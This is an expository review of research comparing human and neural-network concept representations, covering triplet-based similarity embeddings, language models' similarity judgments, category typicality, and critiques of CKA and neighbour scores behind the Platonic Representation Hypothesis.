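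The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which introduced the method, gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might keep them together if the third object is a table, because both are food, but separate them if it is wine. The similarity of two objects is the share of triplets in which people keep them together, so it averages over the context effects that interested Tversky.

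The fitting method gives each object $a$ a vector $x_a$ and measures similarity by the dot product. It assumes that people pick $a$ out of $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probability

$$p(a) = \frac{\exp(x_b\cdot x_c)}{\exp(x_a\cdot x_b)+\exp(x_a\cdot x_c)+\exp(x_b\cdot x_c)},$$

so the more alike $b$ and $c$ are, the more likely $a$ is to be the odd one out. A program then adjusts all the vectors to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

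Suppose the dimensions are food, drink and furniture, and the vectors are (2, 0, 0) for tomato, (1, 2, 0) for milk, (0.5, 2, 0) for wine and (0, 0, 2) for table. The formula predicts that people will keep tomato and milk together 79% of the time when the third object is a table, but only 7% of the time when it is wine. The vectors are the same in both cases, so if people's choices change with the third object, that isn't evidence that the space changes too.

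Dot products alone can't determine the dimensions, because rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product the same. The method therefore forbids negative numbers and penalises vectors with many entries above zero. For example, if an apple is at (2, 0) and a hammer at (0, 2), turning the axes by 45 degrees gives (1.4, 1.4) and (−1.4, 1.4). The new vectors include a negative entry, which is forbidden, and have four non-zero entries instead of two. These restrictions usually make the dimensions easy to name. Using them also means assuming that an object has a few properties which add up and never cancel out.

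People name each dimension afterwards by looking at the objects with the highest values on it. The 66 names listed in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) include "food-related", "red" and "long or thin", but also less tidy ones such as "coarse pattern or many things".

No model can predict the choices perfectly, because people disagree with one another. In a separate experiment, 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, calculate that the majority answer of 29 of them matched the remaining person's answer 67.8% of the time. This practical limit is usually called the noise ceiling. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so a model that predicts 64% of human choices is close to the limit.

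### An image network with familiar-looking dimensions

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) ran the test on VGG-16, an image network from 2014 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so they computed its choices from the vector of 4,096 numbers that each photograph produces in the layer just before the output. In each triplet, they found the two photographs whose vectors had the largest dot product and counted the third as the odd one out. They did this for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs, 13 for each object.

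They then fitted one embedding to these choices and another to the 4.7 million human choices. Each fit began with 150 dimensions and dropped those that applied to hardly any objects, which left 68 for people and 70 for the network. The similar totals mean little, because an earlier version of the method produced 66 dimensions from the same human data. More strikingly, many of the network's dimensions looked like human ones, including "food-related", "round" and "white".

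However, two raters who didn't know which system each dimension came from classed most of the human dimensions as semantic, meaning that they concern what sort of thing an object is. They classed far more of the network's dimensions as visual, or as a mixture of visual and semantic. Four other networks showed the same bias towards visual properties, though it was weaker in CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions.

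Mahner and colleagues tested the network's dimensions in three ways. They made heat maps of the parts of a picture that raised its value on a dimension, used an image generator to produce pictures with the highest possible values, and measured how the values changed when they altered the colour, shape or background of existing pictures. The results largely agreed with the names people had given the dimensions, so the names were right by the usual standards of interpretability research.

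Comparing the network's dimensions directly with human ones gave a less favourable result. The overall similarity tables correlated at 0.55. The best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at about 0.8, and the correlations declined gradually across the remaining pairs. On the animal dimension, some pictures of animals had high values in the human data but very low ones in the network, while cages, mesh and various natural objects had high values only in the network. The network's dimension for string-like things also included other objects.

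This is a serious problem for anyone who names a network's features. The generated pictures fitted the labels, but a generator optimised to produce the best example need not produce a cage, even if cages also have high values. It also can't show which animals have low values. People and the network partly shared the dimension, but the label "animal" overstated their agreement.

Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to see which ones each choice depended on. People and the network often picked the same odd one out because of different dimensions, so agreement in their choices doesn't guarantee that they share dimensions.

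### Language models as participants

Language models can do the task more directly. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same 4.7 million triplets to OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't process images, so it received each object's name and a short definition, while Gemini received the photographs. They then fitted an embedding to each model's answers.

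| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that the system's own embedding predicts | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling for those choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |
| Dimensions per object needed to explain choices | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

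The first row measures how well 66 dimensions summarise each system's own answers, so Gemini's 63.4% means that its choices were orderly, not that they resembled people's. Du and colleagues found that prediction stopped improving at about 60 dimensions and kept 66 for each model to match the human embedding, so the number of dimensions is not itself a finding.

The matches between dimensions are better evidence. Du and colleagues counted a match when a model's dimension correlated with a human one at more than 0.4. Across 1,854 objects, correlations between unrelated dimensions have a standard deviation of only 0.02, so these matches can't be accidents. But two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance, which is a weak basis for giving them the same name. Du and colleagues used an even lower threshold of 0.2 to count 38 dimensions that all three systems shared.

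People had dimensions for red, white and black that neither model had. ChatGPT-3.5 instead had finer semantic distinctions, separating vegetables from fruit, livestock from wild animals, and frozen treats from hot drinks. Mahner and colleagues found the opposite with an image classifier, which relied on appearance more than people did. This contrast between a text model and an image classifier suggests that each model's dimensions depend heavily on what it learned from.

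Du and colleagues also compared the embeddings with brain scans of people looking at photographs of natural scenes. They used a fitted model to estimate each scene's position on the dimensions, then compared the distances between scenes with the distances between the corresponding patterns of brain activity. ChatGPT-3.5's embedding matched the brain activity about 60% as well as the human one did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. The agreement was strongest in regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. When Du and colleagues instead fitted weights to predict the activity at each point in the brain, ChatGPT-3.5's embedding reached 90% of the human level and Gemini's nearly equalled the human level. The embeddings were the same, so much of the apparent improvement came from the more flexible method.

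A model's choices can also give a different similarity space from its vectors. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the similarities derived from choices and from vectors correlated at 0.55. For Qwen2-VL, which also takes images, they correlated at only 0.38, and its choices matched people much better than its vectors did (0.70 against 0.42). Part of that gap may arise because Du and colleagues took the vectors from the part of Qwen2-VL that processes images, before its language model had used them.

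*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used vectors inside language models to predict the human THINGS choices. These vectors also fell short of the noise ceiling and did worse on visual dimensions. The missing colours in ChatGPT-3.5 are therefore probably not just a result of how it answered questions.

### Newer models and what predicts agreement

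The two main models in that experiment are now several generations old, and Du and colleagues could afford only 2,171 triplets for GPT-4. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 open models and, for comparison, OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.4 in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked each open model 35,000 questions about 128 THINGS objects, in the form "which is more similar to a lion, a banjo or a car?"

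They turned each model's answers into a 30-dimensional space, then rotated, shifted and rescaled it to fit the human space as closely as possible. They scored each model by the share of the variation in the human space that its fitted space explained. Because this procedure allows only one overall change of scale, it mostly tests whether distances match.

The best predictor of a high score was instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Models with wider layers also did better. Training on images did not help, and it was associated with lower scores when the other factors were held constant, although few models had this training. A second test with 213 emotion words gave similar results for instruction tuning and layer width.

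However, instruction tuning may improve a model's answers more than its concepts. A model that hasn't learned to answer questions will give noisy replies, and noise in the triplets blurs the fitted space even if the model's internal vectors are good. Studdiford and colleagues found that categories formed tighter clusters after tuning, but less noise would also produce tighter clusters. Scores on an instruction-following benchmark correlated at 0.68 with agreement with people. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the internal vectors before and after tuning.

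Several open models with much lower scores on a standard reasoning benchmark matched people better than GPT-5.4 did. FastText, an older and far smaller system that gives each word one fixed vector, also did notably well. Among the open models, the more capable ones tended to agree more with people, with a correlation of up to 0.74. But a model can evidently become much more capable without its similarity judgments becoming more like people's.

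### Good agreement on groups, weak agreement on typicality

Robins and penguins are both birds, but people consider a robin a much better example. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models share people's categories and judgments of typicality. They digitised three classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and examined the vectors of more than 40 models.

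To compare the models' groups with the human categories, they ran k-means clustering on each model's vectors, with as many clusters as there were human categories. K-means looks for clusters that minimise the total squared distance from each item to the average of its cluster. They then measured the overlap with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance overlap.

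The average score was about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and 0.55 for the best layer of each model. BERT, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, which like FastText give each word a single vector, also did about as well as modern models. The models clearly share many groups with people. The scores may even understate the agreement, because k-means favours compact clusters of similar width and human categories needn't have that shape.

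Shani and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the vectors for each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated the result with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.2 for most models. It was even lower for the layers that best separated the categories than for the input vectors.

This is evidence that the models don't place typical items closest to the category word, but it isn't strong evidence that they don't represent typicality. Other experiments have shown that cosines between word vectors also depend on word frequency and on how unevenly a model's vectors are spread across directions. In Gärdenfors's account, typicality depends on the distance to the average of the category's members, which need not be near the vector for the word "bird". A fairer test would try several measures of typicality and also ask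 the models to rate the items, as people did in the original experiments.

Shani and colleagues also make a larger claim, that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, at the cost of meaning. They score a way of grouping items $X$ into clusters $C$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i\in c}|e_i-\bar e_c|^2,$$

where $e_i$ is the model's vector for item $i$ and $\bar e_c$ is the average vector of cluster $c$. The first term is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is, and depends only on the sizes of the clusters. The second, called distortion, is the average squared distance of items from the middle of their cluster. Lower totals count as more efficient. The models' clusters always had lower totals than the human categories.

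The comparison heavily favours the models, because their clusters come from k-means, which is designed to minimise the second term, the distortion. People formed their categories without seeing the model's vectors, yet the formula measures those categories in the model's space. Suppose a model places a robin at 0 on a line, a bat at 1, a penguin at 5 and a seal at 6. K-means groups robin with bat and penguin with seal, giving a distortion of 0.25. The human categories, birds and mammals, have a distortion of 6.25. The first term is 1 bit for both groupings, so the total is 1.25 for k-means and 7.25 for the human categories.

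In a space fitted to people's judgments, the robin might be next to the penguin and the bat next to the seal. The human categories would then score 1.25 and the model's clusters 7.25. The formula therefore measures how well a grouping fits the space it is scored in. If the two groupings differ, it follows almost automatically that the human categories fit a model's space worse than the model's own clusters do. Supporting a claim about efficiency would require scoring the human categories in a human space, or both groupings in a space that favours neither.

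Shani and colleagues found no reliable correlation between a model's total and its score on a general-knowledge test. They take this as a sign that human "inefficiency" supports flexible thinking. A simpler explanation is that the total doesn't measure anything relevant to the test.

### Training networks to match human distances

A model can group things as people do even if the distances between its groups differ from people's. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, using new odd-one-out triplets at three levels of detail. Some triplets contained three broadly different things, some three things from one category, and some two things from one class and one from another. The researchers tested several image networks before and after training them to match human judgments.

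| Triplet | Before training | After training | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three things from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one class, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before the training, the networks did well on class boundaries, and the best matched the majority answer more often than people agreed with each other. This is possible because the majority answer is less noisy than one person's. On broadly different things, the worst network scored little better than the 33% expected from guessing.

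Karlgren and Kanerva doubted that the global layout of a semantic space means much. People agreed on 62% of the broad comparisons, so their judgments of distant things are far from arbitrary, even if the networks' judgments were nearly so. One network placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one large image model, the teacher, to predict the THINGS choices. They multiplied its vectors by a table of weights and added a constant vector, with a penalty that discouraged changes in which pictures were neighbours. They then used the teacher to predict choices for ten million triplets from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Finally, they trained the other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for the three possible choices, and therefore its uncertainty.

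The training moved the networks' representations of lizards closer to those of other animals. It also made the networks less certain about the broad comparisons that took people longer. Correlations between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times rose from below 0.2 to about 0.5.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better image networks had done before training, but much worse than the trained networks. General training on text and images had therefore not produced human-like distances by 2025.

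Human-like distances evidently help a network to generalise, at least to categories that people have defined. When Muttenthaler and colleagues gave each network one labelled picture per class and tested it on new ones, training on human distances improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases. It also improved accuracy on deliberately difficult photographs by up to 9.5 percentage points. These results don't show that networks arrive at human distances by themselves, since people supplied the distances.

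### Rocks, word pairs and figurative language

People seldom have names for the differences between two pieces of granite, which makes rocks a useful test of perception. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 types. They asked GPT-4o, Llama 4 and other models that take images to rate the similarity of all 64,620 possible pairs from 1 to 9. The researchers used multidimensional scaling to turn each set of ratings into an eight-dimensional space, then rotated it and stretched its axes to match a human space.

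GPT-4o's space matched the human one closely for lightness (a correlation of 0.93), shininess (0.91) and grain size (0.86), but poorly for the difference between red and green (0.32). Increasing GPT-4o's space from eight dimensions to ten before rotating it raised the red-green correlation to 0.80, so the ratings did contain the colour information, but eight dimensions were too few to represent it well. Chance can't explain the higher correlation, because fitting ten unrelated dimensions to 360 rocks would typically give only about 0.17.

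Multidimensional scaling doesn't determine a rotation, so the match means that the human dimensions exist as directions in the model's space, but not that GPT-4o treats them as separate properties. The result is still impressive, because a model has to estimate a rock's position on each dimension from the photograph.

Sanders and colleagues then used the spaces to predict how people who had learned ten rock categories would classify 120 rocks. They used a categorisation model by their co-author Nosofsky, in which people compare a new item with all the examples they remember. The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's answers better than a space built from human similarity ratings. The human space may have done worse simply because it was noisier, since most pairs had only one or two human ratings, whereas the models rated every pair.

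Agreement is weaker in some tasks that involve words. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) asked 115 people which of two pairs was more similar, using words, pictures or a mixture. They also tested 12 embedding models, which turn text or pictures into vectors, and the models only partly agreed with people. The words were paired at random, so many questions must have required a choice between two pairs of unrelated things, like Karlgren and Kanerva's comparison of cows and donkeys with skillets and kettles. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from questions without a clear answer.

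*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared people's and models' judgments of sentences that included sarcasm and slang. The models' ratings of individual sentences, especially GPT-4's, matched people's fairly well. The pattern of similarities between sentences matched much less well, and the match was weaker than the agreement between people. A model can therefore rate single sentences much as people do and still organise them differently.

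### Agreement inherited from people

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and many image networks learn from labels or captions that people chose. If a model groups robins with penguins, it may have learned to do so from people. According to this objection, the agreement is unsurprising and isn't evidence that people and models form the same concepts independently.

Much of the evidence fits this explanation. FastText, Word2Vec and GloVe learn little more than which words appear in similar contexts, yet they match people about as well as far more capable models do. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* finds that language models organise concepts much like Wikidata, a large database of facts compiled by people, and suggests that the models learn this organisation from raw text.

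Models also agree least with people about properties that text conveys poorly. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. The models' ratings matched people's much better for properties such as emotion than for those tied to the senses or movement. An earlier version of this paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on sensory and motor properties and linked this to GPT-4's training on images.

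One reply is that text contains a lot of information about the world, not just about how people label it. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models how similar pairs of colours, sounds and other sensations were. The answers reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral that psychologists use for musical pitch. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* found that people's similarity judgments have much the same structure whether they are based on vision or on language. If language preserves the arrangement that people get from seeing, a model could learn something true about objects from text. But the model could still have inherited that arrangement from the people who wrote the text.

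Networks that learn from pictures without labels provide a better test. In the experiment by Muttenthaler and colleagues, DINOv2, which learns this way, matched people on 57% of the broad comparisons before the extra training. A classifier trained on human labels matched them on only 36%. Labels are therefore not necessary for agreement and don't guarantee it. But Du and colleagues found almost no semantic dimensions in SimCLR, another network that learns without labels. People also chose what to photograph, so even these networks aren't fully independent of human interests.

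How much it matters that models inherit concepts from people depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to label a direction in a model "animal" needs to know only whether the label fits, not where the fit came from. Children also learn many of their categories from other people. But someone who takes agreement between people and models as evidence that any intelligent system would form these concepts needs systems that learned them independently, and the models in these experiments mostly didn't.

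### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

A model's vectors often predict human choices much better after researchers multiply them by a matrix of weights fitted to human data. The weights can stretch some directions, shrink others and mix them. This seems reasonable, because people and a network might use the same properties but give them different importance. But the fitting can also make the distances between concepts match human data in ways that the network's original distances didn't.

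Avitan and Golan tested whether such fitting can still identify the right model. They fitted weights to each of 20 image networks using 4.5 million human THINGS choices. Several networks came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others.

Next, Avitan and Golan simulated people's choices. They picked one of the fitted networks and generated choices from it with as much randomness as real people show. They then returned to the original vectors of all 20 networks, including the source, and fitted new weights to the simulated choices. If the method works, the source should predict new choices best. They repeated this 600 times for each amount of data, using each network as the source 30 times.

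With a few thousand triplets, the network that had produced the choices ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. With 100,000 triplets it still ranked first less than half the time, and with 4.2 million, less than 80%. One version of CLIP often ranked first when another network had produced the choices, so the errors weren't random. Adding ten more networks lowered the success rate to about 70%.

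Networks were harder to identify when the fitting had changed their distances a lot and when their fitted vectors varied in many dimensions, because fitting had removed much of what made them different. Giving all the networks tables of the same size, 500 by 500, didn't make them easier to identify. Without this change, a layer with 2,048 units needs a table of about 4.2 million adjustable weights, roughly one for every triplet in the largest simulation.

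Avitan and Golan found that less flexible fitting makes the right model easier to identify but its predictions less accurate. In a real experiment, the true human representation also isn't among the candidates, so the problem may be worse than in the simulations.

This objection affects some of the evidence much more than the rest. Mahner and colleagues, like Du and colleagues, fitted each embedding to one system's choices and only then compared the results, so no weights could be adjusted to make the model match people. The rotations used for the rocks and by Studdiford and colleagues allow some adjustment, but far less than a full table of weights. The teacher's score on THINGS is weak evidence of how human-like its original vectors were. Gemini's and people's embeddings predicted brain activity almost equally well, but this is weak evidence for the same reason.

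More data of the same kind would help only slowly, because the networks make the same predictions for most randomly chosen triplets. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing triplets for which the candidate models' predictions differ, and limiting the fitting to adjustments justified by something such as differences between people. They also suggest running a simulation like theirs before an experiment, to check that its method could identify the right model if that model were among the candidates.

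## Similarity scores between networks, and whether they converge

Comparing networks with one another gets a little closer to showing whether an independent learner would form the same concepts as people. Some networks learn only from photographs without captions, and others only from text. If both kinds arrange concepts in the same way, that arrangement may come from the world, and people, who live in the same world, might have arrived at it too.

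### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, whatever data they learned from, and converge on a statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, the shadows are data such as photographs and sentences.

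They expect convergence because few representations can serve many tasks at once, because a larger network is more likely to be able to reach the best one, and because training favours simple solutions. All of this assumes that there is one best representation, and they support that assumption with a mathematical argument about how often things occur together. The pointwise mutual information of $a$ and $b$ is

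$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}.$$

If dogs and leashes occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is $\log 4$, about 1.4. When a network learns to tell pairs that really occurred together from random pairs, its vectors fit best, under some conditions, when the dot product of two items' vectors equals the items' PMI plus a constant. If a camera and a writer record the same events, with exactly one picture and one sentence for each, the pictures occur together as often as the corresponding sentences do. A network trained this way on either the pictures or the sentences then has the same dot products, and therefore the same distances.

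The argument thus predicts more than shared groups or neighbours, but it holds only if each picture matches exactly one sentence and each sentence exactly one picture. A caption like "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs, and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to express in any photograph. Huh and colleagues accept that networks can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information.

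Their evidence about people comes from colour. They measured how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and took two language models' vectors for 20 colour words. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn each set of data into a three-dimensional layout. After rotation, the layouts roughly matched CIELAB, a colour space meant to make equal distances look equal to people. But colour is an easy case, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to one surface and differ only in shading.

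Huh and colleagues also compared 78 image networks and found that the ones that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with one another. They then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to image networks and the pictures' captions to language models. Better language models shared more neighbours with the image networks, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether this score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

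### Two scores and their chance baselines

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks by their tables of dot products. Let $x_i$ be one network's vector for item $i$, after subtracting the average of all its vectors, and let $y_i$ be the other network's. With $K_{ij} = x_i\cdot x_j$ and $L_{ij} = y_i\cdot y_j$, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

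Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks using a table of the similarities between every pair of items in each network. The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables, with each table treated as one long vector. The networks can have different numbers of dimensions, and rotating a space or rescaling it evenly doesn't change the score. CKA mainly tests whether the networks share the same distances between items, and it counts every pair, however unrelated the items are.

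The mutual nearest-neighbour score tests neighbours instead. If $N_k(i)$ and $M_k(i)$ are the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in the two networks, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap M_k(i)|}{k}.$$

Huh and colleagues used this score with $k = 10$ because CKA showed only a very weak trend. They argue that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

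One would expect two unrelated networks to score about 0 on either measure, but CKA can be far higher. Suppose that every entry of every vector is an independent random number with average 0 and variance 1, and that there are $n$ items and $d$ dimensions. Each item's dot product with itself is about $d$, while its dot products with other items average 0 and have variance $d$. In the numerator, the products for different items tend to cancel out, but the $n$ items' products with themselves add up to $nd^2$. In each table, the squares add up to about $nd^2 + n^2d$. Therefore

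$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

The neighbour score's baseline is still $k/(n-1)$, the chance that any one item is among another's $k$ nearest neighbours, regardless of the number of dimensions.

| Chance baseline | 1,024 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, 128 dimensions | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| CKA, 1,024 dimensions | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| CKA, 4,096 dimensions | 0.80 | 0.04 |
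| Neighbour score, $k = 10$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

All of CKA's chance agreement comes from comparing items with themselves, so an "unbiased" version leaves those comparisons out. RSA also leaves them out and has a much lower baseline. The figures for CKA are close to a worst case, because real vectors vary far more in some directions than in others. If only 50 directions mattered, the baseline for 1,024 items would be about 0.05.

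Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that even when two networks share part of their signal, the measured CKA approaches 1 as dimensions are added, whatever the true value. With 1,024 items and 1,024 evenly used dimensions, a true CKA of 0.25 would be measured as about 0.63. Larger language models usually have wider layers, so their scores could rise with size even if their agreement did not.

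Researchers also rarely know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. A network with 12 layers and one with 32 have 384 pairs. If the scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the best of 384 would average nearly three standard deviations above the mean, compared with one for the best of four. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but deeper networks still have more chances of a high score. For CKA, the search also tends to pick the layers with the highest chance baselines. The neighbour score is much less affected. With 1,024 items, its standard deviation by chance is only about 0.001, so searching 384 layer pairs would add about 0.003. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a score of 0.16.

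### What remains after a correction for chance

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair each picture with another picture's caption, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and keep the highest. After a few hundred shuffles, they find the threshold $c$ that only 5% of these highest scores exceed. If the original score $s$ is above $c$, the corrected score is $(s-c)/(1-c)$. Otherwise it is 0. For example, an original score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

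They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model, using the 1,024 pictures and captions from the original experiment. The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the neighbour score's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. That correlation measures how closely agreement follows capability. The agreement itself was low, with even the best pair in the original experiment sharing fewer than two neighbours in ten.

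Gröger and colleagues conclude that global convergence largely disappears, and propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which items are near each other. The first conclusion is a little strong, because a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one. Networks could also be very similar without becoming more similar as they grow.

They also report that networks don't agree on the distances between close neighbours. They measured this with a version of CKA that replaces dot products with a bell-curve function of distance, so that only close pairs count. Distances between items become similar in many dimensions, so if the curve is too narrow, every item counts as similar only to itself in both networks. Shuffling the captions then makes no difference, and the corrected score would be 0 even if the distances matched.

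You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, offer a better test. They rescale the distances in each network, then weight each shared neighbour by

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{t}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are its distances in the two networks and $t$ sets the tolerance. A distance that differs by 10% gets a weight of 0.91 when $t = 1$, and 0.39 when $t = 0.1$. Across the same 204 pairs of networks, the corrected neighbour score kept 86% of its value at $t = 1$, 39% at $t = 0.1$ and 6% at $t = 0.01$. The trend with capability also weakened as the tolerance shrank.

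These three percentages are about what we would expect if the mismatches averaged 16% and small ones were more common than large ones. Distances in many dimensions are so similar that 16% can be most of the difference between the distance to a close neighbour and the distance to an unrelated point. The strictest settings are less informative, because ordinary noise would make almost any two networks fail them.

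You and colleagues also dispute the claim that only local structure converges. They link all the items in each network into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects everything, and count the links that two trees share. This score also rises with capability, and across the 204 pairs it correlates with the neighbour score at 0.968. They take the tree score as evidence of global convergence. However, the link from an item to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree, so at least half of the tree's links are nearest-neighbour links. The high correlation is therefore unsurprising, and the tree contains little information about how distant groups relate.

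### What happens with millions of items

Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a red sports car may be the only other vehicle. A vision network and a language model could both place that vehicle closest even if one is more sensitive to the car's pose and the other to its make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the original 1,024 items as queries and enlarging the gallery, the collection searched for neighbours. They mainly compared DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled pictures, with the language model OpenLLaMA.

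| Gallery | Neighbour score, $k = 10$ | Chance baseline | Score divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 items | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 14 |
| 15 million items | 0.008 | 0.0000007 | 12,000 |

The score fell by 0.127 and the chance baseline by 0.0098, so the falling baseline explains at most about 8% of the drop. For a single nearest neighbour, agreement fell from 0.058 to 0.001, and the change in the baseline again explains very little of the drop.

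Agreement rose enormously relative to chance. Koepke and colleagues report that it was about 800 times the chance level for the largest gallery, but their own scores give about 12,000 times. Either figure rules out coincidence, but the neighbourhoods were still dissimilar. On average, more than 99% of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one network were missing from the other network's list. Most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

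Pairs of networks that take the same kind of input did much better, which suggests that a large gallery doesn't make the test too hard for every pair. As the gallery grew to a million items, two sizes of OpenLLaMA kept agreeing on the single nearest neighbour for about 60% of queries, and two sizes of DINOv2 for 35% to 45%. In these comparisons both networks receive exactly the same input, whereas a caption leaves out much of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues therefore had Google's Gemini write new captions of about 500 words for the million-item gallery. These captions raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the gallery grew. Replacing either network didn't prevent the drop, and smaller experiments with text and video, and with text and sound, showed the same pattern.

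The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours, $k$, grew in proportion to the gallery. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are about the nearest 1%, which in a million items means the nearest 10,000. With neighbourhoods that large, better language models still agreed more with DINOv2. When $k$ was fixed at 10 in the million-item gallery, this trend disappeared.

Newer language models don't clearly continue the original trend either. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to the original models' scores and used it to predict the agreement of newer ones. When they measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line's predictions were worse than guessing the newer models' average agreement every time. The predictions were somewhat better when they used tests of predicting text and everyday common sense. This is only weak evidence that convergence has stopped, because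 the experiment reused the original short captions, and a better language model can't recover what a caption leaves out of the picture.

Koepke and colleagues also tested captions and pictures that don't match one to one, using a collection with 11 captions for each picture and another with 12 pictures for each caption. As they added the extra pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour was often another picture with the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour was still a caption for different pictures. The score fell even when they counted any picture or caption from the right source as a match. The fall disappeared when they compared all neighbours within a fixed radius of each item instead of a fixed number of neighbours, so the problem is more with the score than with the networks.

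### Separating classes from individual pictures

ImageNet sorts its photographs into 1,000 classes, so researchers can test agreement about classes separately from agreement about individual pictures. Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with 12 language models that were given Gemini's captions of the same pictures. They corrected the scores by shuffling, as Gröger and colleagues do, and used agreement between two vision networks as a ceiling.

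| What the score compares | Vision–language agreement as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| All pictures, by CKA | 83–92% |
| Class averages, by RSA | 84% |
| Pictures within one class, by RSA | 77–85% |
| All pictures, by RSA | 51–58% |

The figure for class averages is the most favourable because it uses the weakest pair of vision networks as its ceiling. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that the gap isn't due only to details missing from the captions.

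Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on categories but organise the details within them differently. The third row doesn't fit this well. If the networks shared only categories, they would not agree about the pictures within a class, but here their agreement on those pictures is nearly as close to the ceiling as their agreement on class averages. With detailed captions, the networks evidently share some structure within classes.

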